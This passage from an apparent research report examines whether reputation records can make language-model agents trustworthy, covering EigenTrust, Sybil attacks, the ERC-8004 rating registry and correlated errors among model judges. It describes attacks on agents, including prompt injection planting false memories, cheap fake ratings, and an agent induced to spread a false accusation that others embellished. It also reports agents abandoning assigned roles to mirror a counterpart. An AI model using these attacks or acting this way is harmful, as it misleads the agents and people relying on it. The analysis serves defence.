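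A market in names would tend to pass good records to the people who gain most from abusing them. Suppose an honest owner earns 1 per round and values next round's income at 0.99 of this round's. Keeping the name is then worth 100 to the owner. A buyer who could make 150 from a single lie can offer 120 for the name, leaving both better off. An honest buyer with the same income and patience as the owner would pay at most 100.

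An attacker may not need to buy a trusted agent's identity to exploit its reputation. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads as part of its work, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The agent then passes on the attacker's content under its own trusted name. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. A well-trusted agent is a particularly useful target because other agents are more likely to act on its messages.

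An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has replaced or attacked any part of it. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents across 66 set-ups, and found that some agents abandoned their assigned roles and began to mirror the agent they were talking to. A purchasing agent that does this might start arguing for the seller. Its record from working alone, or with people, may be a poor guide to how it behaves with another agent.

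### Is reputation impossible for such agents?

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They treat reputation as a feedback loop in which others observe an agent's behaviour and reward or punish it, and the agent stays honest because it anticipates their response.

On this account, the reputation loop works only if eight conditions hold. The agent must have a lasting identity, behave consistently and meet the same parties repeatedly. Both the agent and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe it. Losing reputation must hurt the agent, a new identity must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from seeing offenders punished. On the same account, people roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied.

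Language-model agents are very easy to copy, and their parts can be replaced. Their persona changes with the prompt, and an operator can wipe or edit their memory. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, whose different personalities may act under one name. They want designers to constrain and monitor agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards.

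This argument is much stronger against using reputation to deter bad behaviour than against using a record to predict accuracy. Hu and colleagues recognise that reputation serves both purposes, but most of their eight conditions matter only for deterrence. A thermometer that has agreed with a reference instrument 500 times deserves some trust, even though punishing it or other thermometers would not change its readings. To predict a peer's accuracy from its record, an orchestrator mainly needs the same process to be answering similar questions.

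Fixed model weights make it easier to predict an agent's behaviour from its record. Hu and colleagues treat fixed weights as a drawback, because an agent whose weights don't change can't durably learn from being punished. But fixed weights also make the agent steadier than a person in one respect, as long as its prompt, tools and memory stay the same. Its answers may still vary at random, but its error rate can be stable.

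Hu and colleagues' direct evidence that agents lack stable identities comes from *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), whose tests, they report, gave a score of 0.0 for identifiability. That score is worrying for anyone who wants to hold an agent to its promises, but it doesn't measure whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy. An agent could do badly on an identity test and still find 94% of flaws. Conversely, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep telling a stable story about who it is while the state that drives its behaviour drifts, so asking a peer whether it has changed is a poor check.

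Even on deterrence, Hu and colleagues' conclusion goes too far. RepuNet's agents cooperated far more with reputations than without them. Hu and colleagues reply, correctly, that RepuNet gave its agents lasting identities and stable configurations, and included no adversaries. But this suggests that reputation fails because of how people deploy agents, which people can change, and not because of what agents are. Hu and colleagues also say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when participants can freely take new names, but Friedman and Resnick found that much of it survives if newcomers accept poor treatment at first.

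### Tying the record to a version

One safeguard that Hu and colleagues recommend, *configuration binding*, is a way to repair reputation. A cryptographic proof links an agent's identity to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change triggers a fresh evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Resetting a score makes sense only if the score was informative about the version that earned it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly proposes including fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour in its identity.

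It is hard to decide how large a change to an agent should reset its record. An agent's memory may change with every conversation, so resetting after every change would never let a record build up. Even with weekly resets, an agent that handles 20 checked claims a week can have a record no better than 20 out of 20, which at 95% confidence rules out only error rates above about 14%.

As a compromise, a platform could carry over the old version's record at a discount, but in Xia and Wang's average the discount cancels, just as β did. If the old version answered 100 out of 100 questions correctly and its record is discounted to a tenth, the new version starts at 10/10, or 1.00, before it has answered anything. With the beta formula, it starts at 11/12, or 0.92, and if the record is discounted to a hundredth, it starts at 2/3. The orchestrator could also test the new version on a sample of old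 questions with known answers, which would catch a general decline in accuracy fairly quickly.

None of this would necessarily catch a hijacked agent, because prompt injection can leave the model, the standing prompt and the tools, and therefore the version, unchanged.

### Holding the operator responsible

A natural reply to Hu and colleagues is that an agent need not fear consequences if its operator does. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors of identity software already register every agent and link it to a verified person or organisation. The paper focuses on designs that would hide this link from businesses and reveal it only to a lawful authority. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that others could be more willing to deal with agents linked to a legal entity, because redress could be easier to obtain.

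This arrangement addresses several of the problems above. An operator can't escape an agent's bad record by whitewashing if the new name can be traced to the same company. Someone who buys a trusted name to tell one profitable lie becomes liable for the lie. An operator that would have to pay for the consequences also has a reason to test a new model before switching to it.

Where nobody knows who the operator is, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can provide some of the same discipline. In an example from Gatta and colleagues with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cheats takes 70% of the volume that clients entrust to it, while continued honesty is worth 60%. A deposit of a little over 10% of the volume would make honesty more profitable, provided that locking up the money cost the agent nothing. Somebody would still have to establish that the agent had cheated before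 it forfeited the deposit.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works today for commercial services with identifiable operators. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, such as an abandoned agent that pays for its own computing, no responsible person remains. They think the market is moving in this direction, but an orchestrator could refuse to deal with agents that have no operator.

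In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also think that tracing each action to a human, which they call "thin" identity, is necessary but insufficient. The human may be bankrupt or in another country, and even a careful one can't review every decision an agent makes. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee.

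Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have legal effect, and the company would lose assets if it caused harm. They argue that the AI systems would guard those assets because they would need money and computing power to achieve their goals. This gives the systems something to lose, but it wouldn't deter an agent whose only goal is one destructive act.

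Much of this is still only proposed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity and accountability schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) found that existing work had not fully solved how to link a user, the code and the responsibility for it in a way others can verify.

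Even a working scheme would mainly affect the operator's incentives and what happens after a loss. An honest, solvent operator that is easy to sue may still not know that a recent model update made its agent worse at finding flaws. The orchestrator could later recover some of its losses, but it would still have acted on a false claim about the library.

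## Can ratings given by other agents be trusted?

Even when an operator ties a record to one exact version of a peer, most of the ratings in it may come from other agents. In the earlier example, an orchestrator had dealt with peer A only four times and took the other 46 of the record's 50 entries from other agents' reports. Each report, such as "A did good work for me", is itself a claim that can be false. Looking up how others rate the reporting agent doesn't settle the question, because those ratings can be false too.

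False ratings can raise a peer's score with unearned praise (*inflated ratings*) or lower it with undeserved blame (*slander*). If A's friends made up all 46 reports, the estimate should fall from 0.94 to the 0.67 that the orchestrator's own four dealings support. If a rival instead adds 45 false complaints to those four dealings, the estimate drops to 4/51, or 0.08.

An orchestrator can partly avoid relying on more ratings to judge a rater by keeping a record of how well the rater's past reports match its own experience of the same peers. This works only where both have dealt with the same peers, and in a large network they mostly won't have. A rater can also exploit this check by reporting accurately on peers the orchestrator knows well and then lying about one the orchestrator has never used.

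### Solving the circle as an equation

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a way to score agents in file-sharing networks, where malicious peers were handing out fake or damaged files. An agent's score is the sum of the ratings it gets from other agents, with each rating weighted by the rater's own score. This definition is circular, because the rater's score also depends on ratings, so EigenTrust looks for a set of scores that is consistent with it.

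Take three agents, P, Q and R, that have dealt with one another as follows.

| Rater | About P | About Q | About R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 9 good, 1 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Q | 6 good, 0 bad | – | 3 good, 1 bad |
| R | 1 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 0 bad | – |

The algorithm first subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. P then gives Q 8 points and R 2, Q gives P 6 and R 2, and R gives P 0 and Q 5.

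Next, it divides each rater's points by their total, so that every rater gives out one unit of trust in total. P gives 0.8 to Q and 0.2 to R, Q gives 0.75 to P and 0.25 to R, and R gives everything to Q. Without this step, a malicious agent could give its friends a million points each.

The algorithm then starts all three agents at 1/3 and recalculates:

P = 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25

Q = 0.8 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.60

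R = 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.15

It puts these new scores back in as the raters' weights, which gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and keeps going until the scores stop changing, at about 0.35, 0.47 and 0.19. (Mathematically, this is the principal eigenvector of the table of trust shares, hence the name.)

These scores are shares of the network's trust, so Q's 0.47 doesn't mean that Q is right 47% of the time. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a bad history from no history, so R's three bad experiences with P count the same as if the two had never met.

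### Agents trusted from the start

Now suppose R registers a second identity, R2, and R and R2 give all their trust to each other. Some trust still flows from P and Q to R, but none flows back. After 20 rounds, P and Q together hold less than 1% of the trust, and R and R2 hold the rest.

EigenTrust's protection against this is a set of *pre-trusted* agents, such as the network's designers or its first few members, who have little reason to wreck what they built. In every round, a fixed fraction a of all trust goes back to them:

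new scores = (1 − a) × (scores from the ratings) + a × (the pre-trusted agents' shares)

The following table shows where the scores settle when P is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.2.

| Situation | P | Q | R | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, nobody pre-trusted | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.19 | – |
| Three agents, P pre-trusted | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 | – |
| R adds R2, nobody pre-trusted | near 0 | near 0 | nearly all, with R2 | nearly all, with R |
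| R adds R2, P pre-trusted | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Pre-trusting P stops the pair from ending up with all the trust, but R still gains from the trick. Its own score rises from 0.15 to 0.26, which puts it ahead of Q, and its second identity also has a decent score. Trust that reaches the pair keeps circulating between them, except for the 20% that returns to P each round.

The circular dependence therefore ends at P, the set of pre-trusted agents, whose trusted status comes from outside the calculation. Kamvar and colleagues call these agents essential and warn against including any member of a malicious group. They report that the system remained highly effective in simulations with up to 70% of the agents in such a group.

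EigenTrust also assumes that an agent that supplies good files will probably rate others honestly. That may be reasonable for people who share music, but less so for strategic peers. A peer that wants influence over other agents' scores can earn it by doing excellent work, then give dishonest ratings.

### One party with many names

R2 is a *Sybil identity*, one of possibly many identities that a single party secretly runs. Unlike a whitewasher, who uses new names one after another, a Sybil attacker uses several at once, usually so that they can vouch for one another.

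In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many, are practically always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. Participants in his model know one another only through messages, so they can check that a new identity belongs to a separate participant only by testing it themselves or by relying on the word of identities they have already accepted.

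A test of whether identities belong to different agents has to require something that one agent can't supply many times over. Suppose each identity must solve a puzzle within a minute, and the puzzle is easy enough for the weakest honest agent. An attacker with 100 times that agent's computing power can pass as 100 agents. If identities can take the test at different times, an attacker with one ordinary machine can pass as 60 more agents every hour. Vouching doesn't help much either, because if any three accepted identities can admit a newcomer, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes.

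The tests would work only if all participants had roughly equal resources and were tested at the same time. Douceur considered this unrealistic for large networks. It seems no more realistic for AI agents, since one model can write under any number of names and operators differ greatly in how much computing power they can buy.

### Why a neutral formula can't resist copies

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of formulas, the symmetric reputation measures, cannot keep Sybil identities from affecting scores. A reputation measure is symmetric, as Traupman defines it, if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged. Such a measure uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no agent special treatment. Plain averages are symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted agents.

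Suppose agent T has the highest score in a network of 1,000 agents. An attacker registers 1,000 new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the original agents did, so that one of them is a copy of T. A symmetric measure, which depends only on the pattern of ratings, must give the copy the same score as T, even though no honest agent has ever dealt with it. This attack works against every symmetric measure except useless ones, such as one that gives every agent the same score.

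A measure can resist copying if it starts from one evaluator. Suppose the orchestrator has given 10 units of trust to peer H and 6 to peer K, based on its own dealings with them. H has given an attacker 2 units, and K has given it 1. If each rating is a pipe as wide as the number of units given, the attacker's score is the most water that could flow to it from the orchestrator, which is 3. The attacker can add a thousand identities and connect them with pipes a million units wide, but no identity can receive more than 3, because all the water must come through the pipes from H and K. The duplicate of T gets nothing, because no pipe connects it to the orchestrator.

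Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which measures of this type are safe from Sybil identities. The measure has to treat one agent differently, and its formula has to stop trust from growing as it circulates among the attacker's identities. EigenTrust with P pre-trusted meets only the first requirement, so it is still vulnerable.

This protection has several costs:

- There is no longer a single public score, because each evaluator gets different numbers and has to compute them separately.
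- An orchestrator with no dealings of its own has no pipes, so every peer scores zero.
- An excellent peer also scores zero if its thousand satisfied clients have no connection to the orchestrator.
- Each of the attacker's thousand identities can still have a score of 3. If the orchestrator counts their ratings separately, the attacker gets 3,000 units of influence from two small pipes.

Agents can still do harm by withholding ratings. If the only path of ratings from the orchestrator to an honest newcomer runs through the attacker, the attacker can cut the newcomer's score to zero without creating any fake agents.

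*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off in decentralised systems between general applicability, operating without a trusted party and resisting Sybil identities. The system it proposes aims to tolerate Sybil identities by limiting what an attacker can gain. Results in this area also depend on how that gain is defined. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that no mechanism meeting three particular requirements could prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that this no longer holds under stricter definitions of an attacker's gain.

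### A public registry in its first months

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, includes a reputation registry that lets almost any account rate any agent. The only check is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. By then the registry had more than 170,000 agents and more than 150,000 feedback records.

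| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
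| Median cost of pushing a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A reviewer may attach proof of a payment or a link to a completed task, but hardly anyone does. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment used by x402, a payment protocol for programs. Some of them may have used a free service or paid another way, so their ratings may be genuine, but a reader can't distinguish them from fakes.

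The ratings also mix different quantities. The standard lets reviewers record anything from a mark out of 100 to a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars, and the registry's summary function can average them all. Even ratings with the same label aren't always comparable. Those labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, presumably because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

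Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two chains had a correlation of only 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, a client could have learned almost nothing about an agent's score on one chain from its score on the other.

### What it costs to move an average

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single extreme value can move an average as far as an attacker wants. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

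The obvious repair is to limit ratings to a range such as 0 to 100. An attacker then needs several perfect ratings to raise an average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the attacker wants to reach a target of τ, the number of extra ratings at 100 is

k = n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. At the median price on Base, these cost about five cents in total. The limit does make a near-perfect average more expensive, but the 380 perfect ratings needed to reach 99 still cost only about a dollar.

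Real agents' scores were even easier to change because the agents had so few ratings, about four each on Base and two on Ethereum. The median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

Replacing the average with the median wouldn't help much in the example, although it would limit the effect of a single extreme rating. If all 20 honest ratings are below 90, the attacker can push the median above 90 with 21 perfect ratings, only one more than it needed with the average. The whole-network copying attack would also be cheap, since reproducing every rating on Ethereum at the median price would cost about $170, excluding the cost of registering the identities.

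Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of manipulation with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, median earnings were $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. But an attacker wouldn't necessarily capture that money, and $0.70 is a very small incentive. The study doesn't establish that any client lost money because of a manipulated score. It may mostly describe a market in which people were experimenting or hoping to be rewarded later for being active.

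### How good is the detection rule?

Xiong and colleagues based their figures for coordinated reviewers on one rule, flagging reviewers whose money came from the same source. Every new blockchain account needs someone to send it a little currency to pay transaction fees, so they traced each reviewer's first funder and, if that funder was also a reviewer, the funder's own first funder.

The rule could flag many innocent reviewers. If a thousand strangers buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange is the first funder of all those accounts. The rule excludes funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. A platform that gives each new user a few cents to get started would cause the same problem. Some platforms did act on behalf of many users. One associated with the Nookplot project registered 6,975 agents on Base and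 passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

It will also miss an attacker who funds each account through a different exchange, and apparently one who funds them through a smart contract. Yet in one of the clearest cases in the study, a single operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again.

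The evidence of coordination is strongest on BNB Smart Chain, where 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and gave the same score of 70 in 73% of them. Unrelated customers of an exchange could share a funder, but they wouldn't rate this way. On Base, the coordinated share of 90.6% is less certain because it relies more heavily on the funding rule and no single case accounts for as much of the feedback.

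Coordinated ratings aren't necessarily dishonest. Removing the flagged ratings lowered the affected scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, as expected if reviewers were inflating them, but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An honest monitoring service that automatically tests thousands of agents from 20 accounts might produce a pattern similar to the one on BNB Smart Chain.

This matters less if the purpose is to count independent opinions. Twenty accounts run by one operator represent one opinion, whether or not the operator is honest. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend capping the influence of each funder or group, which would also harm wrongly flagged reviewers less than deleting their ratings. The finding that at least 98.7% of the records lack evidence of an interaction doesn't depend on the funding rule.

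### Was the average ever meant to be trusted?

ERC-8004 has a reasonable defence, because it doesn't present the raw average as a measure of trust. Its summary function requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers, and the specification warns that averaging over everyone is open to Sybil attacks. It leaves serious scoring to services outside the blockchain, and expects systems that rate the reviewers to emerge. On this view, the registry is only meant to record ratings, so it is unfair to criticise it because its average is unreliable.

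Requiring a list of reviewers is sound in principle because it makes each caller start from its own view of whom to trust, which Cheng and Friedman's result suggests is necessary. But the caller still has to work out which reviewers are reliable, and an orchestrator that already knew this would have much less need for the registry. Xiong and colleagues add that the expected systems for rating reviewers don't yet exist, and that outside scoring services have to work with the same ungrounded feedback.

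The researchers shared their findings with the Ethereum team before publication and included its response. Their recommendations include a fixed scale for each type of rating, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a requirement to show that an interaction took place. Some developers have made partial repairs. The Nuwa project's version of the registry restricts ratings to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the raw average.

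Requiring a payment receipt with each rating would give limited protection. An operator that secretly owns both the reviewer and the agent can pay itself, losing only the fees. A receipt also shows only that money changed hands, so an honest reviewer can attach one to praise for a library check that missed a flaw. Making ratings more expensive as the agent handles more money, which Xiong and colleagues also recommend, seems more promising against fake ratings, though it could discourage honest reviewers who gain nothing by leaving feedback.

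### Fading scores and a pull towards the middle

Cairn, the shared rating service for agents and tools, is built to limit the effect of any single rating. Besides letting evidence lose half its weight every three days, it reports how confident it is in each score. If n is the weight of evidence that hasn't yet faded,

confidence = n ÷ (n + 3)

score = confidence × beta estimate + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

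An agent with no ratings gets a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0, so a client can tell it apart from an agent that many raters have found mediocre. If its first rating is the worst possible, its beta estimate falls to 1/3, but its confidence is only 1/4 and its score is still 0.46. When a client asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3.

These rules protect much better against one malicious rating than against many. Under the formula, 22 fresh perfect ratings raise an unknown agent's score to just above 0.90. At the price of ratings on Base, they would cost about six cents in total. Because ratings fade with age, an attacker has to keep renewing its fakes, but honest ratings fade too, so three new fakes outweigh 20 honest ratings that are nine days old.

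Chard and colleagues found the same limit in simulations. They added slanderers that gave every peer the lowest score. As long as the slanderers were a clear minority, the system almost never condemned an honest agent. As the slanderers approached half of all raters, the system condemned nearly every honest agent. Groups that praised their own members and slandered everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

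Cairn is reliable when most raters are honest, but an attacker can create enough fake (Sybil) identities to outnumber the honest raters. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, which protects it only to the extent that keys are hard to collect. Chard and colleagues describe Sybil attacks as a fundamental threat.

Their simulations also showed that detecting liars depends on how agents use the scores to choose peers. When agents chose peers at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct.) When agents refused to use any peer whose score was below 0.5 or rested on very little evidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because agents no longer produced the ratings that would have exposed the liars. Choosing peers in proportion to their scores kept F1 at 0.94, because low-rated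 peers still got occasional work. Agents that rely on ratings apparently have to keep giving some work to peers they don't trust.

### When honest raters spread a false claim

Even if a network managed to exclude every Sybil identity, its ratings could still be wrong, because real and separate agents copy one another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. Their upvotes and downvotes determined each agent's reputation, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

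The researchers found that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation by inducing that agent to repeat a false accusation against another. The attacker never had to say anything publicly or risk its own reputation. In one test, the accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details. An agent that correctly objected got more downvotes than upvotes.

Asking others for confirmation wasn't a reliable defence. In another test, the attacker controlled several identities that referred a victim to one another, so an agent that checked the story got the same false answer each time. Many agents complied. Others refused on the grounds that repetition by several accounts proved nothing. Some agents later picked up cautious habits from their peers' posts about the attacks.

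Microsoft Research reports these as case studies on one platform, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The false accusation is still harder for reputation systems to handle than the fake reviewers on Base. Most of the 42 agents probably had separate owners and genuine histories, so even a perfect Sybil filter would have let their comments through.

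## How much does agreement among reliable peers add?

Agreement among peers with good records can be very strong evidence or add nothing, depending on whether they reached their answer independently, which their individual records don't establish. When 42 agents joined in a false accusation on Microsoft Research's platform, a newcomer could easily have taken their comments for 42 pieces of evidence, though the accusation came from one attacker.

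### The best weights for independent peers

The log-odds weights from the library case are the best possible ones under certain conditions, as Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, start from the same rule before turning to voters whose choices depend on one another. On a yes-or-no question, a peer with reliability p gets

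weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total weight wins. A peer that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One peer of the better kind therefore outvotes five of the weaker kind, but not six.

The rule is Bayes' rule in logarithms:

log odds after the votes = log odds before + weights of those who say yes − weights of those who say no

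Each condition enters at a particular step:

- Independent errors allow the orchestrator to multiply the peers' odds, and so to add their weights.
- Equal accuracy on true and false claims gives each peer one weight instead of two. If a peer catches 99% of flaws but also flags 20% of sound libraries, its "present" multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 5 and its "absent" divides them by 80.
- Even prior odds make the first term zero. For a rare flaw, it would be strongly negative.
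- With only two possible answers, peers that are wrong must agree with one another. With more options, independent peers would seldom pick the same wrong one, so agreement would count for more.
- The reliabilities must be known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the 1982 result leaves open what to do with estimates. Raw accuracy is a dangerous substitute, because a perfect record of any length would give an infinite weight, which the beta formula avoids.

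Independence is the hardest of these conditions to check from separate logs.

### Three peers that agree

Suppose three peers are each right 90% of the time, the prior odds are even, and all three say that a claim is true. If their errors are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9986.

Suppose that all three peers repeat one common source half the time and work independently the other half. The source, like each peer, is right 90% of the time. The peers are all right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145, and all wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505. The odds that a unanimous claim is true fall to about 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the peers always repeat the source, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is 0.90.

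| How often all three repeat one source | Odds that their unanimous claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 |
| 1% of the time | 367 to 1 | 0.997 |
| 10% of the time | 68 to 1 | 0.986 |
| Half the time | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Always | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

Each peer's own record shows 90% in every row. Repeating a source on just one question in 100 already halves the odds.

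Adding peers doesn't necessarily help. With twenty such peers that repeat the source half the time, a unanimous claim has only a 0.91 probability of being true, lower than with three. Twenty peers working separately would all be right only 12% of the time, so if all twenty agree, they were probably copying. A vote of 19 to 1 would be much better evidence, because in this example the peers can split only when they work separately. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes the extreme case, in which all voters follow one shared signal and the result is exactly as reliable as that signal, however many people vote.

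### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option, on average, 60% of the time on Helm, where random choices would match 33% of the time, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choices would match 13% of the time. Because wrong answers bunch together, agreement on a question with many options is weaker evidence than it would be if errors were spread evenly.

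This measure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. The correlation between their errors does. It is 0 for independent peers and 1 for peers that always fail together, and it is exactly 0.5 for the three peers that copy half the time. A standard formula converts an average correlation ρ among n peers into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

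*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

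When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is much better than a typical judge's 68%, so their agreement was evidence, but nine independent judges who agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the items were often ambiguous and the "right" answer was the majority view of the annotators. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent voting.

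Kohli found that the established methods, including weighting each judge by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. Weighting can shift influence among the nine judges, but it can't add evidence that none of them has.

More capable models may make more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. They prompted five small open models in two ways each to make ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Kim and colleagues had also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

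Models' errors are also correlated on other kinds of question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The forecasting figures probably overstate the problem, because an unforeseeable event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

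A majority can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Agreement can still be useful where the models' errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across models was the best practical way to choose among twelve candidate solutions from one strong model. On one benchmark, choosing this way scored 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most frequent answer.

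### Does it help to use different developers?

An orchestrator might hope to get independent answers by choosing peers from different companies. The measured benefit is small.

| Measurement | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models as judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

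The upper two rows come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which compared 15 models from nine developers. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Some links between models are also invisible from outside. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

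Mixing strong and weak models seems to produce more varied errors. Among the models Hossain and colleagues tested, the errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so independence adds little accuracy when it comes from peers that are often wrong.

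Comparing what models write may reveal more about whether they share errors than comparing who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's. Among 38 models, the pairs whose texts differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

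### Σ-Mem, a memory for peers and their relations

A system can also record which peers succeed and fail together. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) builds a memory that keeps this record and a separate one of each peer's competence.

The central model, which plays the orchestrator's part, turns each question into a list of numbers, φ, so that similar questions get similar lists. Each peer has a table of numbers, M, which starts at zero and changes after every question:

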